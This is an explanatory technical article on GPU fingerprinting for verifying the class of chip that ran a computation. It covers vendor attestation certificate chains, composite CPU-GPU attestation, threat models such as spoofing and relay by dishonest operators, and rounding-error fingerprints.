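# Fingerprinting GPUs to bind computation to a specific device class

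## What it means to bind a computation to a class of GPU

GPU fingerprinting is a set of methods for identifying what kind of graphics processing unit (GPU) produced a result. A GPU is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and companies train and run most large AI models on GPUs. Different GPU designs round numbers slightly differently and take different amounts of time to fetch data from memory. Measurable differences like these can serve as fingerprints. If all GPUs of one class share a trait that other GPUs lack, someone who cannot inspect a machine may still be able to check which class of GPU it uses. Researchers have proposed such checks for cloud customers, owners of valuable AI models, and governments that want to monitor advanced chips.

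*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of a customer who pays to run a language model on an H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. The customer sends prompts over a network and receives only the model's words, encoded as numbers, and sometimes the scores used to choose them. The customer cannot confirm that an H100 did the work, and the seller can save money by running the model, or a slightly degraded version of it, on cheaper hardware.

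Several firms may stand between the customer and the machine. In *ClusterMAX 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe renting an H100 through the marketplace GPU.net and finding that it came from the Montreal site of another provider, NexGen Cloud. Such resale is ordinary, but it leaves the customer relying on a label passed along by other firms. Suppliers may also offer fake GPUs. The head of the GPU rental network io.net said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect in 2024 to collect the rewards it pays to suppliers, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The company sets its suppliers computing puzzles to check that the hardware is real and performs as its owner claims, as its page on *proof of work* explains.

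### Four things a verifier could want to know

The prover operates a GPU and makes a claim about it, and the verifier checks the claim. The easiest claim to check is about the GPU's device class, a set of GPUs that the verifier treats as interchangeable, usually one product such as the H100. To check it, the verifier needs only a class fingerprint, a trait that GPUs of one class share and others lack.

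It is harder to verify that the same chip responded today and last month. Two H100s have the same design, so the verifier needs an individual fingerprint, a trait that differs between GPUs of the same model because manufacturing never produces two identical chips.

To locate a chip from the delay of its reply, a verifier must first know which chip replied. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from within about 100 km. But Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an operator could move the real chip and leave a decoy behind to reply.

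Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, treat a GPU's class, its identity as an individual chip, and its location as separate claims that a cloud customer might check. It is harder still to check what work the GPU did, because an operator can run a different model on the right chip in the right building. The most direct check, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, is to repeat the computation from the same input with a trusted implementation and compare the results. Exact comparison is difficult because rounding depends on the order of operations, which varies with the hardware and software settings. Accepting approximate matches leaves room for hidden messages in the output or unreported jobs in the same batch. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that an auditor with the right records can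 often reproduce the output to the last bit, and treats the accumulated rounding errors as a signature of both the hardware and the software.

A binding links a GPU fingerprint to a computation, and the link should fail if the computation ran on another class of GPU. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) propose one such link in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They want to rule out only a different model of GPU, and accept that the operator may send the work to another GPU of the same model somewhere else.

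### The parts of a GPU that matter here

In NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a guide to the company's CUDA software platform, the host is the central processor (CPU) and its memory, and the device is the GPU and its memory. A program starts on the host and launches kernels, functions that run on the GPU in parallel threads, often millions of them. The host therefore sits between a remote verifier and the GPU, which matters if the verifier distrusts whoever runs the host.

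The threads run on streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which each have their own arithmetic circuits and small, fast memories. The number of SMs varies by product. Alpay and Alpay counted 80 on a V100 and 132 on an H200. The SMs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices and add up the products. Tensor cores do most of the arithmetic in large language models.

A GPU stores data in layers. Each SM has a small L1 cache for recently used data, all SMs share a larger L2 cache, and both caches are backed by the GPU's main memory, or VRAM, which in data-centre GPUs is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The time a read takes depends on which layer holds the data and, on some large chips, which side of the chip the data is on. Engineers measure these delays in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip. On NVIDIA's B200, which joins two pieces of silicon in one package, Alpay and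 Alpay found that a read took an extra 30 cycles, or 15.5 billionths of a second, when it crossed from one piece to the other.

Most programmers use NVIDIA's CUDA libraries for matrix arithmetic instead of writing their own code, mainly cuBLAS for linear algebra and cuDNN for neural networks. These libraries select a kernel to suit the chip and the size of the problem. The selection affects the order of additions and hence the rounding, so a trait that looks like a property of the chip may come partly from the software.

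### How narrow a class can be

The GeForce RTX 3090, a graphics card for games, belongs to several classes at once. Its vendor is NVIDIA, its architecture (the general plan behind a generation of chips) is Ampere, and its chip design is GA102. NVIDIA also uses GA102 in the RTX 3080, the RTX A6000 for workstations and the A40 for data centres. The full design has 84 SMs. As a product, the RTX 3090 has 82 of them and 24 GB of memory, while the RTX A6000 has all 84 and 48 GB. The only level below the product is the individual chip, which has its own manufacturing variations.

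A given test may work at one of these levels and fail at the next. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, counted the clock cycles that various GPUs need to add numbers repeatedly. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 both took 309,338 cycles. The A100, an Ampere GPU with a different chip design, took 307,289. The count separates two chip designs within one architecture but cannot separate two products that share a design. Counting SMs would distinguish the RTX 3090 from the RTX A6000, but not the RTX A6000 from the A40, which has the same core counts and memory size. Chips also differ in memory. The A100 has 40 MB of L2 cache, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher*, while a full GA102 has 6 MB.

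GPUs can also be grouped by their arithmetic results. Zhang and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a group of hardware and software setups that give bit-identical results for one computation. In their tests on image classifiers, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti fell into the same equivalence class, although NVIDIA sells them as different products. A change of software can also move the same GPU into a different equivalence class.

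Even a single product name can cover different hardware. Lockwood (2026) notes in *Custom H100 GPUs* that NVIDIA sold at least one customer, Meta, a non-standard H100 with about 95 GiB of HBM2e memory. The verifier must decide before testing whether such a device counts as an H100. If it uses the standard card as its reference, it may reject a customer's genuine GPU.

### From enrolment to a decision

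Most fingerprint checks follow the same sequence. During enrolment, the verifier records how a GPU behaves under conditions the verifier trusts. Later it sends the prover a challenge, which is a fresh and unpredictable input. The prover runs the test and returns a response, which the verifier compares with its record to reach a verdict. Attestation, the general practice of giving evidence about a machine's identity and state to someone who cannot inspect it, works in much the same way. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), separates the verifier, who appraises the evidence, from the "relying party", who acts on the verdict, so a cloud customer could leave the checking to an auditor. Machines can also send evidence unprompted or as a continuous stream (IETF, 2025), but a challenge lets the verifier itself ensure that the evidence is new.

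Tee and Happel designed a test to identify individual chips. A GPU's streaming multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. If the verifier stored only one fingerprint per GPU, the operator could save the first answer, move the chip, and resend that answer at every later check. The test therefore takes a random number, the seed, which changes the race. The verifier records the results for many seeds before the GPU ships to its buyer, then sends a different one of those seeds at each check. The pool of possible seeds must be too large for the operator to run them all in advance.

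The test used 24 H200 GPUs, with two seeds and ten runs per seed. The distance between two fingerprints was the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. Fingerprints from the same GPU were generally closer together than fingerprints from different GPUs, with occasional large deviations. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time.

Enrolling a class of GPU takes less work than enrolling individual chips, because in principle the verifier needs only a reference GPU of each class, not a record of every chip on the market. Zhang and colleagues assume that the verifier can rent one GPU of each candidate class. For an arithmetic test, the verifier can then compute the expected answer to a new challenge on its reference GPU.

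The verifier usually accepts a response *r* when *d*(*r*, *e*) ≤ *t*, where *e* is the enrolled record, *d*(*r*, *e*) is the distance between the two, and *t* is a chosen threshold. Monfared and colleagues apply a rule of this form to time. Their verifier sends a series of puzzles, averages the time the GPU takes to return a valid answer, and accepts if the average is at most 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable rate of work in rounds per unit of time.

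Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a rate for each. The *false accept rate (FAR)* is the proportion of wrongful claims that the check confirms, such as when an A100 passes as an H100. The *false reject rate* is the proportion of truthful claims that the check denies. A looser threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. For unlocking a phone, NIST suggests that a good balance might let in a stranger once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000. GPU checks may need lower error rates because they are repeated. A marketplace that tested 1,000 honest GPUs every hour would run 24,000 tests a day, and a false reject rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 24 false alarms daily.

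The 98.8% from the H200 experiment measures how often the closest of 24 enrolled GPUs was the right one, which is neither of these rates. A GPU that nobody had enrolled would also have a closest match. A false acceptance rate for GPUs of other classes with honest operators also gives little guidance about an operator who tries to imitate the right class.

### Who might cheat, and what they control

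The most ordinary adversary is a reseller who charges for one GPU and supplies a cheaper one. Alpay and Alpay add that the reseller may behave properly at enrolment and move the job afterwards, or replay evidence from another machine. The customer's defences depend on their level of access. Zhang and colleagues assume a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs, whereas Alpay and Alpay assume a tenant who can run kernels on the rented GPU, but without administrator rights.

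Stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, pose a different problem because no verifier is watching when the thief runs the model. Clifford and colleagues scramble the weights with a key derived from the authorised hardware's fingerprint. They assume the thief has the scrambled weights and knows the model's structure but lacks the right GPU. The fingerprint must be hard to guess and identical every time, so it cannot vary with a fresh challenge. They do not try to stop someone with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they say a knowledgeable attacker could get around any of their locking methods with enough effort.

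The hardest case is an operator who controls both host and GPU, such as a company whose use of AI chips an inspector wants to check. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the verifier then has to establish that the prover could not tamper with the production of the evidence and that the claims are accurate. Cankaya considers "covert" adversaries, who comply with monitoring only when cheating would probably be caught.

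Monfared and colleagues distinguish four cases by what the verifier can trust. Two involve a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter.

| Host | GPU | What the verifier has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | No trustworthy reports from the machine; only the correctness and timing of its answers |
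| Runs inside a TEE | Untrusted | Sound handling of challenges and logs on the host; the GPU remains opaque |
| Confidential computing | Confidential computing | A secure channel that the vendor supports, with basic protection for reports; no guaranteed account of how the GPU spends its time |
| Trusted, for example tamper-resistant | Untrusted | Challenges from a reliable host, and rough timing signals from the GPU |

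They concentrate on the case where the host is untrusted, so any delay the machine reports is an unverified claim by the operator. The verifier has to measure the delay with its own clock, and that measurement also includes network delays. With a trusted host, the same measurement could be made next to the GPU.

Three kinds of evidence could support a claim about a GPU's class. The manufacturer can give each chip a secret key for signing statements about its identity, or the verifier can look for characteristic rounding errors in results or measure delays in reaching different parts of memory. These kinds of evidence differ in how narrowly they can identify the class, and in whether they cover the customer's own job or only a test that ran alongside it. They also differ in how a verifier would detect three kinds of deception. In spoofing, a GPU of one class passes as another. In cloning,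 another device answers with a copied key or fingerprint. In relay, the operator forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns its answer.

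## The case for signed identities from the manufacturer

The most direct way to learn a GPU's class is to have its manufacturer certify it. During production, the manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign statements about itself, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the secret key. A signature is either valid or invalid, so the verifier doesn't have to choose a threshold, as it would when comparing rounding errors or memory delays. The verifier also doesn't need a reference GPU, because the manufacturer in effect enrolled every chip at the factory.

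Signed evidence can also identify the individual chip, show which firmware it runs, and link that chip to the protected environment that runs a customer's job. Alpay and Alpay's own method relies on memory delays and needs no vendor key, but they still call vendor attestation "the stronger primitive when the hardware exposes it".

NVIDIA offers this kind of attestation as part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect code and data from the machine's operator while the GPU processes them. The company has published only parts of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out more of it by studying an H100. They added tracing code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted the certificates and reports passing through it, and compared what they saw with the company's patents.

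### Keys and certificates

NVIDIA burns a unique, permanent Device Identity Key into each chip during manufacture, and only SEC2, a security processor inside the GPU, can access it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate key pair, the Attestation Key, which it derives at startup. Code in read-only boot memory runs first, and the GPU checks and loads the next piece of firmware. It then derives the Attestation Key from a fused secret and measurements of specific firmware. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if the measured code changes. Changing that firmware therefore gives the chip a different Attestation Key, which the old key's certificate does not match.

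The verifier traces this freshly derived key back to NVIDIA through five certificates, each of which ties a public key to its holder.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public Attestation Key; the Device Identity Key signs it |
| Device Identity | GPU | Identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU; NVIDIA's Provisioner authority signs it |
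| Provisioner | NVIDIA driver | Connects the chip's identity to the certificates above it |
| Model | NVIDIA driver | Sits between the Provisioner and Root certificates |
| Root | Verifier's own copy | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point for trust |

The driver supplies a root certificate too, but a compromised driver could supply a false one with a false chain beneath it, so the verifier replaces it with a copy it already holds. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, so NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a chip if someone has copied its key.

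The name of the Model Certificate suggests that NVIDIA issues one for each GPU model or chip design. If so, every genuine chip's certificate chain would pass through the certificate for its model on the way to the root, and the chain alone would distinguish an H100 from a B200. But Gu and colleagues do not describe the certificate's contents. The token that NVIDIA's verification service returns at the end of the process has a documented field that identifies the device class more clearly.

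### From nonce to verdict

Once the certificates pass, the verifier requests a report and supplies a nonce, a single-use random number that serves as the challenge. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that an NVIDIA Hopper GPU includes the nonce in its report and signs the report with the private Attestation Key. A report saved from an earlier check would contain the wrong nonce.

The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component, such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that the GPU uses to start. The verifier uses these identifiers to fetch reference integrity manifests, files in which NVIDIA lists the measurements it expects for each version. The manifests have their own signatures and certificates, which the verifier traces to another locally stored root certificate. It then compares every measurement in the report with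 the permitted values, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds, according to NVIDIA's white paper on the system, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

Signed identities are a strong defence against spoofing. An operator may be able to change the model name a machine displays, or slow a fast GPU to the speed of another, but neither gives an A100 the identity key of an H100. To pass an A100 off as an H100, the operator would have to extract a key from a real H100, forward the request to one, or find a flaw in the scheme.

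### The fields for class and chip

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can do the checking for a customer. It returns a token, which is a signed, machine-readable list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the official list of these claims, defines `hwmodel` as the GPU's hardware model and `ueid` as its "Universal Entity Id". Other claims show whether the nonce matched, secure boot was on, debugging facilities were off, and the measurements agreed with the manifests.

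In a sample token from the documentation for Intel's attestation service (Intel, 2026), two Blackwell GPUs have the same `hwmodel` value, "GB100", but different 48-digit `ueid` values. The `hwmodel` field therefore identifies the device class, and `ueid` identifies the individual GPU. To enforce a class, a customer can write a short rule that accepts the machine only if every GPU has the expected `hwmodel`.

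GB100 is a chip design, though, and two products built on one design could have the same value in this field, just as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 share the GA102 design. The field might also fail to reveal a non-standard version, such as the H100 with unusual memory that NVIDIA sold to Meta. A customer who cares about the exact product could record the `ueid` of each GPU at delivery and check for the same values later, or measure the amount of memory from inside the protected environment.

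A third field, `x-nvidia-gpu-arch-check`, is a poor test of device class. NVIDIA defines it as true when the architecture is "either AMPERE or HOPPER", so it would not distinguish those two generations. It is also true for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's samples, which suggests that NVIDIA has updated the software but not the definition. A verifier should instead compare `hwmodel` with the model it expects.

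Signed identities can still produce false rejections, but for different reasons than measured fingerprints. In another of Intel's samples, one of two GB100 GPUs fails because its driver and VBIOS versions do not match the manifests. Its certificates and signature are valid, so the chip is genuine and of the right class, but the overall result is "false". A verifier that only needs to establish the class could read the separate fields and accept the GPU, while one that also checks the firmware should reject it. Either rule can be set in advance, whereas noise in a timing test causes some errors that no rule can remove.

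### Tying the GPU to the job

A GPU's signature does not by itself show that a customer's job ran on that GPU. NVIDIA's scheme links the job to the GPU through the central processor. A cloud job usually runs in a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that may share a physical server with others. Some processors can run a confidential VM, whose memory the server's operator cannot read or alter. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which has a stronger version called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential computing requires such a processor, which can sign a report on the software that the VM started with.

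Composite attestation combines the two reports. In Intel's service, a client program collects evidence from the confidential VM and from the GPU driver. Intel checks the CPU's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's signed answer in its own token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel also offers GPU-only attestation but does not consider this a complete solution, because the GPU depends on the confidential VM to manage the data it receives.

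Two valid reports side by side would prove only that someone had access to a genuine CPU and a genuine GPU. An encrypted session between the GPU and the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM ties the two together more strongly. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the driver and the GPU's firmware set up this session with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They then use the secret to encrypt their traffic. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that all the session keys came from one master secret, including 32 keys for the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

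If the CPU's report covers both the NVIDIA driver and the program that checks the GPU, the customer knows that trustworthy software in the VM examined the GPU and holds the session keys. The host passes encrypted data between the VM and the GPU but cannot read it, and another GPU could not decrypt it. The GPU destroys its keys when it resets. A reseller who passes the first check honestly therefore cannot secretly move the running job to a cheaper GPU, because the replacement would need a new session and have to pass attestation itself.

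Some designs also let a remote verifier see the connection. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which software in the VM obtains NVIDIA's signed attestation report, then places it, with details of the machine, in a field that Intel reserves for user data in the CPU's own report, the TDX quote. The CPU signs the whole quote, so nobody can substitute another GPU's report without invalidating the signature. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters managed with Kubernetes, also includes the GPU's evidence in one combined report for the machine.

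On the Blackwell machines in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, so sensitive data cannot reach an unchecked GPU. The customer's own connection to the VM is weaker. Researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to such a connection, and none prevented relaying, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

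### Which GPUs have a signed identity

At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* listed four GPU products for its confidential-container design, which runs packaged applications inside confidential VMs. The design also required particular AMD or Intel server processors.

| GPU | Support for confidential computing |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | One GPU per VM, or all eight in certain servers through a mode called Protected PCIe |
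| B200 | One or several GPUs per VM |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | One GPU per VM |
| Rubin generation | Advertised by NVIDIA, but not on the list |
| A100, V100 and others older than Hopper | Not on the list; NVIDIA introduced the feature with Hopper |
| Consumer cards such as the RTX 5090 | Not on the list |

For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises a single protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs. Protection for groups of GPUs has already changed between generations. Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it.

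AMD has an equivalent for its Instinct MI350 series of data-centre GPUs, which it advertises as "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" (AMD, 2025). DICE is an industry standard for deriving a device's keys from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, much as NVIDIA derives its Attestation Key. For the MI350P, a newer product in the series, AMD recommends its own EPYC 9005 processors with SEV. According to AMD, another technology, SEV Trusted I/O, lets a protected VM retrieve a device's identity and configuration before trusting it. How useful this is for checking a GPU's class depends on whether the identity names a product, a chip design or only the manufacturer.

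Many GPUs on the rental market therefore have no signed identity. Alpay and Alpay give this as their main reason for seeking another method, since online marketplaces rent out many consumer and workstation cards. Even a supported GPU may not help if the provider has not set up the server for confidential computing. NVIDIA's confidential-container design requires the operator to configure every GPU in a server for confidential computing and assign them all to one VM. A provider that rents out the GPUs in an eight-GPU server separately would have to change how it rents them.

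The gap matters less for the most expensive hardware. A customer paying for H100s can require attestation in the contract, and a seller who has only A100s cannot provide it. An honest seller of A100s cannot use attestation to prove its claim either. Measured fingerprints could fill that gap, as could software-only schemes such as SAGE, which uses a protected area of the CPU to establish trust in the GPU.

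Coverage is also a problem for a government that wants to know where advanced chips are. A valid signature proves that an H100 is present, but an operator could hide one by leaving confidential computing switched off and describing the machine as something older. A signed identity therefore works best when the operator benefits from proving that it has a certain GPU. If the operator would rather hide the GPU, the verifier needs other evidence that the chip exists, such as a sales record.

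### Trust in the vendor

The scheme relies on NVIDIA to keep its signing keys safe, certify only genuine chips and publish correct reference measurements. If the company made a mistake or a government forced it to sign a false certificate, checking the signature would not reveal the problem.

The verifier also depends on NVIDIA's online services. When NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable, Intel's composite service returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel can reduce the effect of an outage by using a local verifier instead of sending each report to NVIDIA for a verdict, but the local verifier still gets its manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

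Outsiders have limited means of checking the design. Gu and colleagues could not be certain which security processor performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents differed on this point. They judged that this didn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They also found that some control information travelled unencrypted between the confidential VM and the GPU, which could let a hostile host observe activity and perhaps disturb the order of commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. These weaknesses affect the job's protection more than the chip's identity, but they are a reason not to assume that a closed design is sound just because its certificates validate.

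A verifier who avoids vendor keys by enrolling a reference H100 must still trust NVIDIA or a supplier that the card is an H100. For an ordinary cloud customer, this dependence on NVIDIA seems a minor drawback. The customer mainly fears a dishonest reseller, and NVIDIA has little to gain by helping that reseller pass off an old GPU as a new one. The dependence is a more serious obstacle between rival governments, because one may not accept the word of a company under the other's jurisdiction.

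### Physical access and what vendors have fixed

NVIDIA claims protection against only some attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system should resist software attacks and "basic physical attacks," such as using a device to record traffic between the CPU and the GPU. They place "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service out of scope. Gu and colleagues give one example of an excluded attack, opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections, and note that it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

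A reseller trying to save money on a rented GPU has little reason to go that far. The exclusion matters more if the operator owns the building, has years to work in and expects a large benefit from deceiving an inspector. Denial of service is easier to deal with because, although an operator can always refuse to answer, the verifier can treat a refusal as a failed check.

SecurityWeek reports that researchers have published attacks that break the protected environments on Intel and AMD processors. These attacks also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, according to the report, because the GPU relies on the confidential VM for trust. In October 2025, AMD announced that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's security announcement on the same research, *TEE.fail* (2025), left the company's position on such attacks unchanged.

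Vendors repair flaws in software and firmware. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for a flaw in the library that checks TDX quotes. The flaw could have left customers without enough detail to verify a machine's security. Composite attestation helps a verifier see whether an operator has kept up with repairs. In one of Intel's sample tokens, the GPUs pass every check, but the CPU is marked "OutOfDate" with six security advisories. A verifier that looked only at the GPU results would accept the machine.

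No software update can establish who has physical control of a machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, therefore argues for a separate endorsement of who holds the hardware and how well they protect it from tampering. A verifier would check that endorsement alongside the attestation. An inspector might base it on seals, cameras or visits to the data centre, and would need to trust whoever maintained the seals and cameras.

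## The case for arithmetic errors as a fingerprint

Even GPUs without a signing key round numbers, and a verifier can look for the rounding errors of a particular device class in the results of ordinary computation. This approach works on consumer cards and needs no help from the manufacturer or special server configuration. Network delays do not affect it, because the verifier checks the numbers themselves rather than how long they took to arrive.

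*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) gives a small example. The calculation amounts to adding up ten thousand copies of 0.02 × 0.005, so the exact answer is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, an A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

### Why correct GPUs give different answers

A computer stores most numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation: a sign, a fixed number of digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. The 16-bit format FP16, which many AI models use, has room for 11 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2048, but only the even numbers from there to 4096. The number 2049 lies exactly halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 2048. The order of the additions therefore affects the answer:

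- (2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048
- 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

A GPU usually adds a long list of numbers by dividing it among many threads, which add up their own parts and then combine the partial sums. A chip with more streaming multiprocessors, or a new version of the software, may divide the list differently and so add the numbers in a different order. All of these orders are legitimate. A large language model performs billions of such additions for every word it produces.

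A second source of difference is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes *a* × *b* + *c* and rounds only once, at the end. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and computes 1.01 × 0.99 − 1. With separate instructions, the product 0.9999 rounds to 1.00 and the answer is 0. With a fused instruction, the answer is −0.0001.

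The library's choice of kernel can change the method of calculation as well as the order. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) studied this for convolution, an operation common in image models. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. Some algorithms rearrange the image so that the convolution becomes one large matrix multiplication. Winograd's method transforms the data first to reduce the number of multiplications, and another method uses Fourier transforms. In exact arithmetic the results would be the same, but the transformations introduce rounding errors of their own.

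TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework used in the experiments, times the available convolution algorithms on the GPU just before the first run and uses the fastest. In one image classifier, a GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithm for each of the first 15 convolutions. Their results diverged in the last three, where the GTX 1650 used Winograd's method and the RTX 2070 used matrix multiplication.

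### Differences inside the tensor cores

Tensor cores add a source of difference in the circuits themselves. NVIDIA's documentation doesn't specify the order in which they add numbers or how they round. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out these rules for the Volta, Turing and Ampere generations in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*. They wrote the possible designs as logical formulas and used an automated theorem prover to find inputs on which two designs would give different answers. They then ran those inputs on one GPU from each generation to see which design matched.

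All three generations multiply 16-bit numbers exactly. To add the products, a tensor core first shifts them so that they line up with the largest term, as a person lines up decimal points before adding a column of figures. It cuts off any digits that fall beyond the end of the column, adds what remains, and adjusts the total to fit the output format. The generations differ in two respects:

| Generation | Terms added at once | Binary digits kept per term |
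|---|---|---|
| Volta and Turing | 4 products and a running total | 24 |
| Ampere | 8 products and a running total | 25 |

The extra digit can change a result. For example, the sum 1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ equals 1 under the rules for Volta and Turing, because both small terms lie just beyond the last digit and are dropped. The sum is about 1.00000012 under the rules for Ampere, because both terms are kept after the shift and add up to 2⁻²³, which is just large enough to appear in a 32-bit result.

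Cutting off digits before the addition also breaks the standard rules for rounding. Earlier researchers concluded that tensor cores round towards zero, in which case 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ would give the next representable number below 2. The Volta and Turing tensor cores return 2 because they cut off the small term before subtracting.

A fingerprint based on the circuits' arithmetic should be more stable than one based on a library's choice of kernel, because a software update cannot change how many digits the hardware keeps. But it probably separates only generations, not products, and it does not separate Volta from Turing, which behave identically. Valpey and colleagues tested only the RTX A6000 for Ampere, so they did not compare products within that generation. Their preliminary tests suggested that Hopper keeps more digits than these earlier generations.

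### From rounding errors to equivalence classes

Investigators can sometimes trace a photograph to a particular camera by the noise in the image. In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) proposed using rounding errors in a similar way to identify the machine that ran a neural network. They ran three image classifiers on nine CPU-only machines, some local and some in the cloud, and grouped machines whose outputs matched to the last bit. The simplest classifier split the machines into four groups, and the other two split them into six each. When they removed the convolutions from the simplest network, all nine machines gave identical results.

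They also tested whether the differences came from the processor or the software. Before a model runs, the software can prepare an execution plan, which is a list of operations optimised for the machine. They saved these plans on three of the machines and exchanged them. A given plan produced the same output on every machine, but plans from different machines could produce different outputs on the same machine. In this test, the fingerprint came from how the software had adapted to each processor, so an operator who copied another machine's plan would also have copied its fingerprint.

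The 2023 experiments extended the method to 75 hardware platforms, 11 of them with GPUs. A single model and input produced up to 26 different outputs across the platforms. No platform with a GPU shared its output with any other platform, so the output identified the GPU. This is the study's most favourable result for fingerprinting, though with so few GPUs there were few chances for two to match.

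However, the same GPU did not always give the same output. Of 99 results on GPUs, 39 varied between runs. A P100 ran one model 33 times on the same input, used six different sequences of algorithms, and gave four different outputs. TensorFlow times each algorithm only once and picks the fastest, so brief competition for the connection between CPU and GPU can change its choice. A verifier could record several acceptable outputs for each GPU. It could also require a setting that makes TensorFlow use the first available algorithm. GPUs that support different algorithms could still give different outputs under that setting, which would help the verifier tell them apart.

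More arithmetic does not always produce more equivalence classes. With a single convolution, Schlögl and colleagues never found more than four, in an experiment that seems to have used only CPUs. The errors grew with the number of multiplications, but the number of classes peaked before the largest convolutions. A complete network can produce more classes, because errors from one layer feed into the next. It can also merge classes. For example, many networks replace negative values with zero after each convolution, which erases small differences between negative numbers.

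The number of classes also depends on the number format. The same image classifier split one set of CPU platforms into three classes in 16-bit arithmetic, nine in 32-bit and four in 64-bit. A verifier who can choose the test can therefore look for a model and format that produce many classes.

### A hash of accumulated errors

A customer who can run programs on a rented GPU can use a purpose-built test, the finite-precision fingerprint from Clifford and colleagues. It uses a small network of three linear layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The weights and the input are random numbers generated from a fixed seed, so they are the same on every machine.

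The program first runs the input alone, then in larger and larger batches of identical copies. With exact arithmetic, every copy would give the same output. In practice, the library may select a different kernel for a larger batch, which changes the output slightly. For each batch size, the program subtracts the new outputs from the original one and adds up the differences. It then applies SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, to the list of totals. The resulting string depends on how the GPU's errors change with batch size.

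GPUs of the same model gave the same string as long as they used the same software version. The table shows the first eight characters of the string for several GPUs under two versions of the machine-learning framework PyTorch and CUDA.

| GPU | PyTorch 1.13, CUDA 11.7 | PyTorch 2.2, CUDA 12.1 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | e6f5c511 | 58aebc55 |
| RTX 3090 | 9e85db98 | Not reported |
| RTX A6000 | 5bcb8550 | 68085f05 |
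| A40 | 5bcb8550 | 68085f05 |
| RTX 4090 | 812929c0 | d8392b1a |
| H100 NVL | 834a709b | 8399893d |

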